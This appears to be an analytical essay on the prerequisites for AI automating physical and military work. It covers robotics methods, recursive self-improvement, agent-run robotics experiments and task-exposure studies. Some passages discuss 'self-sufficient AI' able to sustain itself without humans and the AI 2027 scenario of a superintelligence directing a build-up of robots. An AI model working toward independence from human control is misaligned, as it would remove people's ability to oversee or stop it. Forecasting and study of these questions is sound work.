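# What AI would need to automate physical labour and military roles

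## Physical and military work, and the capabilities said to be missing

Physical labour is work on material things, such as laying pipe, repairing a machine or stacking a shelf. Much military work is also physical, with the added difficulty that somebody is trying to stop it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far advanced much further in desk work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-open problems in mathematics. What stops AI from doing physical and military work too?

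Gao and Huang (2026) used language models, calibrated with a panel of 31 experts, to break 1,961 work activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into 15,817 small actions. On their index of how open work is to automation, planning and design averaged 0.499 and physical work with tools 0.054. These rough estimates don't explain the gap. Explanations differ widely, partly because people have different end goals in mind.

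### Four end points

Robots have long been able to do single tasks. Factories run millions of industrial arms, which weld, grind and lift with more force and precision than a human arm. But engineers have to plan every motion in advance, and Binder notes in a longer companion piece, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, that this integration costs several times as much as the arm itself. The arms are therefore used for high-volume jobs with little variation. A driverless taxi handles far more variety, but it also does only one task, driving.

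In AI-directed human labour, people do the manual work and AI tells them how, so no robots are needed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated production might grow, describes workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can follow the job and give advice. Its rough guess is a tenfold rise in physical output: about 2 times from more productive workers, 3 times from better-run firms and 2 times from office workers who switch to manual jobs. The factor of 3 looks generous because it comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms may owe part of their lead to machinery or customers, which advice can't supply. The argument that this stage could arrive well before capable robots is stronger, because the stage requires progress only in cognitive work.

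Automating nearly all physical work means that machines do the handling as well. Forethought puts the end of this process at the point where robots beat the best human manual workers at every task. Binder estimates that if people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the twentieth. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks the remaining work would be scattered across the world, since a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine and a fibre cable in a crawl space needs somebody in the crawl space. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI-measurement organisation METR, wonders whether a few thousand people alongside millions of robots might be enough. Binder's estimate holds only if the freed workers can get to wherever the remaining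 work is.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined her term "self-sufficient AI" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips, and the AI would have to find substitutes when a material ran out. The AI and robots would have to do even the last one per cent of the necessary work, since no humans would remain to do it. The target is still narrower in one respect than automating nearly all physical work, because an economy without people has no use for waiters or babysitters. Self-sufficiency also depends on what people choose to install, because an AI that could run a power plant is not self-sufficient while humans still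 run the plants. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

Armed forces have rough counterparts to all this. A drone can fly itself into one kind of target, and software can draw up orders for soldiers to follow. Machines might take over nearly every post, in supply as well as at the front. In the most extreme case, a force might replace its own losses without human involvement. Binder expects an automated economy to need no workers to build its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, but does not predict an army without people.

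Writers often measure how far these end points are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their definitions of AGI vary. Cotra quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Binder means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, though a system that handles essentially all remote tasks is good enough for his purposes. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost.

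Defining AGI as AI that can do all remote work leaves an ambiguity, because people fly drones, drive cranes and perform surgery from a distance. If those jobs count as remote work, an AGI can operate machinery by definition. Binder regards excluding them as gerrymandering, because doing all remote work already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and learning on the job. Someone who doubts that skill at a screen carries over to operating machinery can take "remote" to mean "at a screen", and treat the claim that an AGI could also operate machinery as one that needs evidence.

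### The parts of a robot, and a failed pump

A robot has sensors, a controller, actuators, a gripper or hand, and a power source. Suppose a mobile robot with two arms has to replace a failed pump in a factory's cooling circuit.

A gauge on the pipe shows almost no pressure although the pump's motor is drawing current, which suggests a fault inside the pump. Cameras on the robot locate the pump among its pipes, and sensors in the joints measure the angle of each arm. The controller turns these sensor readings into motor commands. ISO (2021), the international standard for robotics vocabulary, includes both hardware and software in the term "controller". Recent controllers often combine a large, slow model that picks the next step with a fast control loop that adjusts the arm during that step.

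Before taking anything apart, the robot has to lock out the electricity, close the valves on either side of the pump and drain the water between them. Then it unplugs the cable and undoes the bolts. The actuators, mostly electric motors in the joints, supply the force, which reaches the bolts through the gripper or through a socket wrench mounted on the arm in its place. If a bolt sits behind a flange, out of sight of every camera, the robot must find it by feel, and a force sensor in the wrist has to show whether the bolt is turning or its corners are wearing off. Binder says automation may lag longest in this kind of blind work, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch.

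The robot must then lift the pump. If the pump weighs forty kilograms, the arms must hold it without the base tipping over. The robot must fit the new pump with a fresh gasket, line up the holes, and start each bolt straight in its thread before tightening them all evenly. It then reconnects the cable, opens the valves, lets out the trapped air, restores the power and checks for drips. It does all of this on battery power, and Lee says a typical prototype lasts an hour or two on a charge.

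A person could have done the diagnosis from an office. The factory's owner could make the rest of the job easier by using pumps that slide onto locating pins and connect through fittings made for machines. The robot would then hardly need to feel for anything, though most pumps now in service aren't built this way.

### Teleoperation, imitation and trial and error

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, either to do a job or to record training data. People have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, so machines have long done skilled physical work when a skilled person controls them.

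Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each piece of data pairs sensor readings with the demonstrator's action, and training adjusts the controller (researchers call a learned one a policy) until it assigns high probability to the demonstrated actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of the right grip on a wet cup, which is hard to specify but can be captured in a demonstration. A controller can copy its demonstrations closely and still fail in a situation they left out, such as a bolt that has rusted solid.

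Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error against a score. Someone has to design the score, and the controller makes its errors on real equipment unless it trains in simulation. A robot learning to fit pumps purely by trial, for example, would cause many floods. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, gives these two problems as the reason to prefer imitation for robots in the real world.

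### Moravec's paradox

Diagnosing the pump has tended to be easier for machines than starting the bolt, though most people would call the diagnosis the skilled part of the job and the bolt the trivial part. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

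Moravec (1991) recalls that in the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that already reasoned about as well as college freshmen. The best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level when somebody typed in the moves, yet a robot to move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. Moravec explained the difference by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at both, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old and people do it badly without noticing. *The Universal Robot* nonetheless tentatively dates robots that reason to 2030 to 2040, and suggests that they and their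 successors could replace people in every essential task.

Moravec's paradox persists partly because people want a rule for predicting what AI will be able to do next. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, uses it to sketch how hard various economic tasks will be to automate, and calls the result speculative. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains the paradox as a shortage of data. People don't post detailed instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because they can already do it and can't put it into words.

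Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, tested its own model on chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. The company collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks and reports an average success rate of 52%. A comparison model that lacked the earlier training on robot data completed none of the tasks. These are the company's own figures, and a robot that fails about half the time would be of little use in a home. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that such chores will always be hard for machines.

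In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox doesn't deserve its authority because nobody has tested it. A proper test would sample all kinds of tasks, including the many that are easy for both people and machines (noughts and crosses) or hard for both (predicting stock prices). He says AI researchers leave these out because they find the easy ones dull and the hard ones hopeless, so the tasks that remain are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

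This objection to using the paradox for forecasts seems right, but it doesn't refute the narrower observation that machines are currently much better at desk work than manual work. Forethought's reasons for expecting cognitive work to be automated first don't depend on evolution. Documents already record how people do cognitive work, while physical data costs money to gather, and virtual tasks avoid the frictions of the real world.

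### What writers say is missing

Cotra leans towards the view that today's humanoid robots are of so little use because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies. Lee puts more weight on hands, energy use and the cost of repair. Binder summarises the argument of Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch that current approaches do not try to reproduce. Others focus on the number of robots rather than the individual robot, or on the AI research that might come first.

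| Proposed prerequisite | What it would mean | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | AI does AI research, and its own capability grows rapidly (an intelligence explosion) | Forethought, which expects this to begin before robots multiply |
| General manipulation | Robots handle many kinds of objects, for many tasks, in places new to them | Cotra |
| Training data | Controllers have enough varied records of physical work to learn from | Physical Intelligence |
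| Adequate bodies | Robots have the hands, touch and balance that the work calls for | Lee; Brooks |
| Reliability | Robots run for long periods, and repairs are cheap | Lee |
| Mass production | Factories turn out enough robots, and the stock doubles quickly | Lee; Binder |
| Operation against an enemy | Machines keep working while an opponent jams, deceives and shoots at them | None of these writers; combat itself imposes it |

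The final row has no proposer because the writers in the table mostly have factories, mines and building sites in mind. Obstacles in those places, such as a rusted bolt, do not adapt to defeat the robot as a military opponent would.

Some of these prerequisites can substitute for others. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He also says that an AI-run society that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could use robots that broke down once a week and keep repairing or replacing them.

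## Whether AI must first learn to improve itself

In some forecasts of automated manual work, AI first takes over the job of improving AI. Each improved version does the job faster, and before long the result is superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking. Superintelligence then solves the remaining problems with robots. If automating manual work requires this process, known as recursive self-improvement, then the timing depends mainly on what happens inside a few AI companies. Other writers think that capable robots can be built without it, or that it would help robotics less than people suppose.

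### AI research first, robots second

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of the argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). It goes roughly like this:

1. AI researchers do their jobs entirely on computers, so AI can take over those jobs without robots.
2. Automated researchers produce so much that progress stays fast until it reaches superintelligence, even though new ideas get harder to find.
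3. Robotics is mostly a problem of machine-learning algorithms.
4. So superintelligence solves robotics, and an industrial explosion follows, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories.

This section takes its claims about harder ideas and about robotics from *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a reader's digest of the essays. Some doubters say that AI will struggle to do everything, and point to robots. Aschenbrenner replies that AI needs to automate only AI research, and "we don't need robotics" for that. If he is right, self-improvement could come before capable robots, but it doesn't follow that capable robots need self-improvement. His argument doesn't rule out companies training good robots by ordinary means in the meantime.

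The scenario *AI 2027* gives dates for the same sequence of events. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, and machines run most of the economy by about 2029. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the physical build-up starts with human workers. A superintelligence called Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories, inside special zones where the American and Chinese governments have waived the usual rules. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. The scenario attributes this build-up to Agent-5's management and its designs, which are generations ahead of human ones, but does not explain how the robots learned to handle objects.

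Forethought expects the same order, for reasons that don't require superintelligence. It points out that cognitive tasks have a better supply of data, involve no physical friction and vary less than physical tasks. AI research varies especially little, since a researcher mostly reads, writes code and runs experiments on a computer cluster, whereas manual workers lay bricks, gut fish and rewire lifts. Forethought also expects physical automation to go more slowly once it has begun. It estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. These ranges overlap, so they make a weak argument by themselves. A more convincing argument is that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build its first few million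 good robots.

These are all reasons why AI research is the easier target, but they leave open whether the harder target depends on it. Forethought describes some dependence in the other direction, because certain technologies may not speed up until there are more factories and equipment to run experiments with, and an industrial explosion would supply AI with more energy and chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical view in which neither comes first. AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get a little smarter again. On that view, AI takes over physical work gradually, over decades.

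### Operating a robot as remote work

Binder's forecast assumes AGI, but "no additional new technologies and no recursive self-improvement to superintelligence".

He argues that an AI able to do remote jobs as varied as mechanical engineering and animation would already have the skills to learn to operate machinery, if given access to it. Suitable machinery exists, such as the remote-controlled submersibles that operators have used to build underwater structures. Remote control has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, because a machine that needs its own operator saves no labour. If AI replaced the operator, general-purpose machines would be worth building.

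The submersibles are better evidence here than the animators, because an animator can spend an afternoon animating a falling cup, while a robot has a fraction of a second to catch one. Binder responds that the methods behind progress in language and vision also work on recordings of teleoperated machines, and have already produced controllers that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This seems right, but it means that companies must train AI to operate robots, using data that somebody has to collect, rather than getting that ability automatically with AGI.

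Binder's assumption also leaves open how AI reaches human ability, since he rules out only self-improvement beyond that level. He says that current systems are not close to AGI. If companies can close that gap only by having AI do much of the research, then his robots also depend on self-improvement, but at an earlier stage.

### Prototypes and wear tests

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an essay on how sensitive robotics is to progress in AI, criticises predictions of very fast robotics progress for never specifying what needs to be solved. It grants that automated researchers could find better training algorithms and build better simulated environments for robots to practise in. They would still make slower progress in robotics than in AI research, because they would eventually have to test new robot controllers on real robots, which costs money and breaks things, whereas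 they could test improvements to automated AI researchers entirely on a computer.

The essay then supposes that AI has found the best possible software for existing machines. Robots could do some useful new work, it argues, but their hands and motors would still be too limited for some human tasks, so the hardware has to improve too. The essay reviews touch-sensor and artificial-muscle projects funded by the British research agency ARIA to see how much of that improvement an AI could achieve by thinking. An AI could propose materials, or a sensor layout that needs less wiring. But models of new materials need experimental data, and simulation is a poor substitute for testing an artificial skin through a month of intense use.

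If a new finger takes a month to make and a month to wear out, and engineers need six rounds to get it right, the project takes a year even if the AI does all its thinking overnight. Making fifty versions at once might save some rounds, and a good simulation could eliminate the worst designs before anyone makes them. Inference Magazine treats the quality of simulation as the deciding factor, because hardware research could go very fast only if a computer could answer every question about weight, manufacture and durability.

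This argument is about speed, and it gives no reason to think that people and present-day AI couldn't develop the same hardware more slowly. The essay also judges robots by whether they can do all human tasks. Binder requires only that they can do the tasks needed to build more machines, and he expects someone to work out the last few while the machine economy grows.

One reader objected beneath the essay that the AI could pilot robots directly instead of researching better algorithms for them. The reader argued that people can learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, and that an AI produced by an intelligence explosion should do at least as well. The reader, who claimed no expertise, had the impression that teleoperated robots were more capable and affordable than the rest of the industry would suggest, and remembered a video, probably at least ten years old, of one cleaning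 a messy house.

This is a strong reply to the essay's worries about data and algorithms. If a human operator can get a robot to do a job, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the control is missing. But the reply doesn't help with jobs that human operators can't get the robot to do. An operator can't feel a hidden bolt through a gripper without touch sensors, or keep a worn gearbox running forever. A video of a tidy house doesn't show how long the robot took or how often it broke down. The reader also assumes the AI can think fast enough to control the robot in real time.

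The reply makes an intelligence explosion look less necessary. The people who operate robots aren't superintelligent, so if piloting is enough, AI needs only the skill of a trained human operator.

### How far self-improvement has got

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it with no human involved. "Leads" is AL4, meaning AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and reached AL5 in none of it.

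Anthropic rated itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI has produced, and says it has not reached recursive self-improvement. The share of work Claude leads is also a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks and people still have to finish the others before the next model is ready, it may arrive only slightly sooner.

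*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a small outside test with a less favourable outcome. Agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both sets of results.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. Its model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises as companies need less computing power to train an AI of a given ability. Each gain in efficiency changes how hard the next one is to find, and also makes AI more capable and therefore better at research.

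Write *s* for the percentage change in the output of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1% and AI's capability stays the same. Write *c* for the percentage gain in capability that comes from the same 1%, and *r* for the percentage rise in new improvements from a 1% gain in capability. Progress then accelerates by itself if

*s* + *c* × *r* > 1

The threshold is 1 because improvements add to a growing stock, so the growth rate rises only if the additions grow faster than the stock. With invented figures of *s* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the total is 0.8, and growth slows unless companies add people or chips. If AI becomes a better researcher and *r* rises to 1.5, the total is 1.05, and growth speeds up without more people or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* alone has been well below 1, so whether the total exceeds 1 depends mostly on how much AI contributes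 to its own research.

To estimate that, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. They find that for acceleration to be self-sustaining, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came out. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and a 15% gain about 4 times. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They also think the gain has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Shortages of data, human judgement or chips for experiments could hold it back.

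According to their paper, AI might get rapidly better at "narrow" skills, such as optimising the benchmarks used in AI research, without getting better at the broad range of economically valuable tasks. In that case, AI could rapidly improve itself while robots stayed clumsy, and Aschenbrenner's argument that superintelligence would lead to working robots would fail.

### AI agents as robotics researchers

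AI agents have begun to do robotics research, so experiments can partly test whether skill at AI research carries over to robots. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), one coding agent used four graphics processors to run experiments on a walking controller for a simulated four-legged robot. Much of its work was dealing with engineering problems, such as a simulator that had trouble starting.

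Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave coding agents real robots at eight stations, each with its own two-armed robot, computer and agent. First, people helped the agents set limits on the robots' movements, build a routine for putting the objects back, and develop a program to judge success, which the agents wrote from a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. After that, the agents worked alone. They read research papers, changed the training code, tried the results on the robots and copied one another's best ideas.

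The robots learned to push a T-shaped block into position, insert pins into 4-millimetre holes and cut a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, counting an episode as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries. This measure is generous, because a robot that succeeded on only 40% of attempts, each independent, would also complete the task about 99% of the time with one try and eight retries. Recovering from a mistake is still a useful skill, and the robot had seen its earlier failure before it retried.

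Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents on a block-pushing task. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on a real robot, where friction and contact varied between trials. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the task only from about five hours to two. Robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for a reply from the language model, and with more robots the agents spent more of their time reading one another's work. Faster thinking by the agents would therefore have sped up the research in this laboratory.

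*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents learn or just make more attempts. The agents worked on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, writing programs to control the robots and saving useful routines for later tasks if they chose. Some of the apparent progress came only from repeated attempts. On RoboLab, a set of 105 cluttered simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with three short fresh attempts than with one long session. But saved routines did help some models, and a model could benefit from routines written by another. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 46.9% of RoboLab trials with no saved routines, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with those written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

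Later sessions inherited mistakes just as easily. One run of Opus 5 built a checker to tell whether an object was in place. The checker reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Later sessions kept using it, so the robot kept stopping without trying again to grasp the object. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. An agent that improves its own methods needs a reliable measure of success, and in robotics that measure has to come from the physical world.

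In the part of the study closest to ordinary robotics research, an Opus 5 agent trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The agent wrote programs to do the tasks, recorded their successful runs and trained the network to imitate them. On 40 simulated household tasks, the network succeeded 94.0% of the time, about as often as the programs. On RoboLab, it succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the programs. RoboLab's simulator is slow, so the agent collected about a seventh as many recordings per hour. The network's success rate was 20.8% on tasks with fewer than 50 recorded successes and 94.0% on tasks with at least 300. Some of that difference must be due to task difficulty, since harder tasks yield fewer successes to record. Still, the agent ran short of training data, much as human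 researchers do.

The physical tasks included putting a banana in a bowl, turning a cup upright and stacking blocks. Agents practised each task for up to 12 hours, and their programs were then tested on ten scenes that a person had arranged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 41.4% and Opus 5 35.6%. Astra scored 88.0% when it chose each movement live instead of using its program. This supports the reader who thought AI could pilot robots directly. But live episodes took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for programs, and the comparison is based on only one practice run per model and five scenes per task.

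Wang and colleagues reviewed all 116 failed or partly failed evaluations and found no scene that was physically impossible. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen, usually after a single mishap in practice. Fable 5.1, for instance, had settled on a maximum reach of 0.49 metres, though tilting the gripper would have extended it to 0.56. On these tasks, at least, control limited the robots more than their bodies did, as Binder would expect. Their bodies still mattered, because some gripper pads wore through during practice.

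Work on a robot hand gives some support to Inference Magazine's point about simulation too. Fable 5.1 also learned to type digits with a 22-jointed hand at about five keys a second, after two and a half hours on the real hand. Wang and colleagues later found it hard to simulate that hand accurately. If a simulator can't yet reproduce an existing hand, it probably can't show how a new one would wear.

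### Necessary, or only faster

AI probably does not need to learn to improve itself before it can automate physical labour and military roles. In these experiments, agents changed programs, notes and a separate robot model, but their underlying language models did not change. AI can therefore do some useful robotics research without recursive self-improvement. Human operators already do skilled jobs through robots, so there is also little reason to think that most physical work needs better-than-human intelligence.

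The main uncertainty is how companies would develop AI with a human operator's abilities. They may need AI to do a large share of the research. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is gradually taking on more of that research, so self-improvement may have no clear start date. But this help falls far short of the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and it could improve robots before anyone builds superintelligence.

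Self-improvement would probably speed up progress most in control software. Without saved routines, the models in *SEAR* ranked in the same order on most of the simulated task sets as on a general index of AI ability, and a one-point lead on that index went with a 15-point lead on RoboLab. This is some evidence that general progress carries over to robots, but it isn't firm, because *SEAR* tested only five models, with three runs of each. Self-improvement would help less with training data, because better algorithms may need fewer recordings, but people or machines would still have to make them. It would help least with durability, because a better designer would need fewer prototypes, but each wear test would take as long as before.

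## Which tasks need a body and which need hands

Few physical jobs consist entirely of physical work. A technician who replaces a pump also reads gauges, orders the part and fills in a log, none of which requires a robot's hands. How good those hands must be depends partly on how much work is left once software and sensors do the rest.

### From industries to single tasks

Binder has tried to count this for an economy whose only purpose is to build more of itself. He works in five steps:

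1. He picks the industries. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Robots need motors, motors need copper, and copper needs mines and electricity. Binder replaces the human labour in the tables with chips and robots, then calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the mix, and consumer goods and most services all but vanish.
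2. He lists the occupations those industries rely on.
3. He splits each occupation into the detailed work activities in O\*NET.
4. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it.
5. He sorts the activities into categories, according to what it would take to automate them.

| What the work calls for | Share of tasks | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| No body: the task is unnecessary, or a remote worker could do it | just over half | Data collection, paperwork, coordination |
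| Operating a machine | 6% | Driving a lorry or a crane |
| Perception | 8% | Reading an instrument, measuring a part |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Assembling, installing, repairing |

A machine operator supplies only perception and control signals, so Binder would add sensors to the machine and let an AI operate it. He would use fixed instruments for most perception work, and a cheap drone or four-legged robot where someone now has to walk around.

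The remaining third of tasks need movement and dexterity. By Binder's count, half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can design out most of the variation. Another 32% is outdoor field work, and 18% is in maintenance and repair occupations. Manual maintenance and repair is therefore about 6% of all labour in the economy he considers.

These figures depend on Binder's judgement at the last step. For example, inspecting a gearbox counts as perception if a fixed camera can see the gears, but as manual work if somebody has to take the cover off first. He also admits that his classes of manual work overlap, since factory workers repair machines and much maintenance is routine.

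The weights create a less obvious problem because they reflect how many people do a task rather than how long they spend on it. Suppose a mechanic spends six hours a day on repairs and half an hour on records. If O\*NET has one activity for each, the two count equally, which overstates record-keeping twelvefold relative to repairs.

The economy is also hypothetical and leaves out nurses, cooks and cleaners, so the 33% doesn't measure how much of today's manual work needs hands. Predicting when robots will replace care workers would require a different study.

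### What robots can do now

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covers the whole US economy and rates present-day robots, whereas Binder assumes AGI. It finds that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34% of all working hours. According to the breakdown in El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), robots can do 49.8% of physical tasks only in places built around them, such as assembly lines. They cannot do another 26.3% anywhere, because they lack the fine motor skill or balance. So robots can do only about a quarter of physical tasks in workplaces not built for them.

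Anthropic and Binder largely agree about which work is easy for robots. Driving and warehouse jobs rank as highly exposed, while robots can do little general repair work even in tightly controlled settings. The need for purpose-built settings would also be less of an obstacle in the economy Binder describes than in ours, because it would build most of its factories from scratch.

The comparison does suggest that Binder's third is too low. According to El Español, physical tasks take up 46% of all American working hours. Binder's machine operation, perception and manual work add up to 47% of tasks, but one would expect a much higher share, because his economy has lost the teachers, lawyers and sales staff who make up so much of the real one. The two studies may define physical work differently, but counting people instead of hours could explain some of the gap.

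Anthropic's ratings have weaknesses too. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, a Swedish news report on the study, notes that the company used its own model, Claude, to help judge what robots can do. Even when robots can do a task, commercial use may still be far off. Epoch AI finds that robots handle objects commercially mostly in controlled places where the task is simple, such as warehouse picking.

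Two other indices give repair work opposite scores. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, had a language model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities relate to the 52 human abilities that O\*NET tracks. Installation and repair ranked fifth of 22 job families for exposure to robots. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks on factors such as how much data exists about them and how much they depend on know-how that people can't easily put into words. Maintenance was among the least exposed.

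The two results are compatible. Sartor and colleagues ignore whether robots have the necessary capabilities yet, and call their index an upper bound, whereas Schaal scores the features that make a task hard to automate. Robots capable of repair would change that work a great deal, but they are hard to develop.

### Floppy, hidden and cramped

Binder guesses that if everything had to be automated today, even an AGI with the best available machines could not do a few per cent of tasks.

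Assembling wire harnesses is a clear example of work that needs hands. A harness is the bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or a machine. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but none can route a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. A cable has no fixed shape, almost every variant of a harness is different, and manual labour has so far been cheaper than purpose-built machinery. Part of the difficulty is predicting how a cable will move when pulled, which an AGI should manage about as well as a person. The rest is adjusting the grip at the moment of contact, which requires better sensors as well as better AI.

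Work done by feel, such as on the hidden bolt behind the pump's flange or on connectors inside a crowded cabinet, may take longer to automate. In the index by Sartor and colleagues, removing touch and force sensing changes the ranking of occupations less than removing any other capability. That doesn't show that touch is unimportant, because the index treats capabilities as separable and so can't represent tasks like the hidden bolt, which fail unless reach, grip and touch all work together.

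Repairs in cramped places combine these problems with others. Breakdowns are irregular, and the objects around the broken part limit how a robot can approach it. The robot may also have to push hard from an awkward position. People push about three times harder when braced against something firm than when standing free. Binder suggests that a robot could brace itself by clipping onto the structure or clamping onto a heavy weight wheeled in beside it, so pushing hard enough looks like the easiest of these problems to solve.

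Changing the job is often simpler than improving the robot, and factories already do this. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from changes in torque, and a robot can lay a bead of sealant where a worker would have stuck down a gasket, though a person usually still has to feed in and position the parts. Builders can buy whole power rooms, already tested at the factory, and install each as a single unit. Airlines and data centres replace a cramped repair with a simple swap by putting in a good module and mending the failed one on a bench, where the space suits machines.

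Redesign does little for equipment already in service, but this matters less the faster the economy grows. If the stock of equipment doubled every year, the original equipment would make up at most a sixteenth of the total after four years, and owners could scrap the worst of it or keep paying people to repair it. In an economy growing at an ordinary pace, awkward old equipment disappears only as it wears out, which can take decades.

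### One task in twenty

Binder's forecast can hold even if some tasks are never automated. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 mines with 200 workers each, and machines take over 95% of the work, leaving enough for ten people at each mine. The same 20,000 miners can now staff 2,000 mines, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. In general, if people must still do a fraction *f* of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/*f*.

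Lee objected, in response to Cotra and not to Binder, that the leftover work is scattered. Suppose each mine still has small jobs for four different trades and can't wait for workers to travel there. Keeping one person on site day and night takes about five employees, allowing for shifts and holidays, so covering four trades takes about twenty. The 20,000 miners can then run only 1,000 mines, which limits output growth to tenfold.

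So far Lee's point has halved Binder's figure, but the difference grows as the machines improve. When people do only one task in a hundred, Binder's rule allows growth by a factor of a hundred. But each mine still needs its twenty people in case something goes wrong, so growth is still limited to a factor of ten.

AI-directed human labour would change the staffing estimate again. It is the first of Forethought's three stages of automation, and Binder expects it to make people useful at unfamiliar manual jobs. If one person with an earpiece can do the work of all four trades under instruction, five employees are enough to keep someone on site. However, if one task in twenty needs a person, there is still enough work for ten employees.

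| Work left to people | Work can go to anyone, anywhere | Four trades always on site | One AI-directed worker always on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 20 | 20 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| 1 task in 100 | 100 times | 10 times | 40 times |

*How far output could grow before labour ran short, in the invented example.*

The mines could also get bigger instead of more numerous, so each crew would produce more. Lee's argument is therefore strongest where sites are small, remote and numerous, as with telephone poles. It implies a limit on the industrial growth Binder describes but doesn't rule that growth out, though it would rule out self-sufficient AI.

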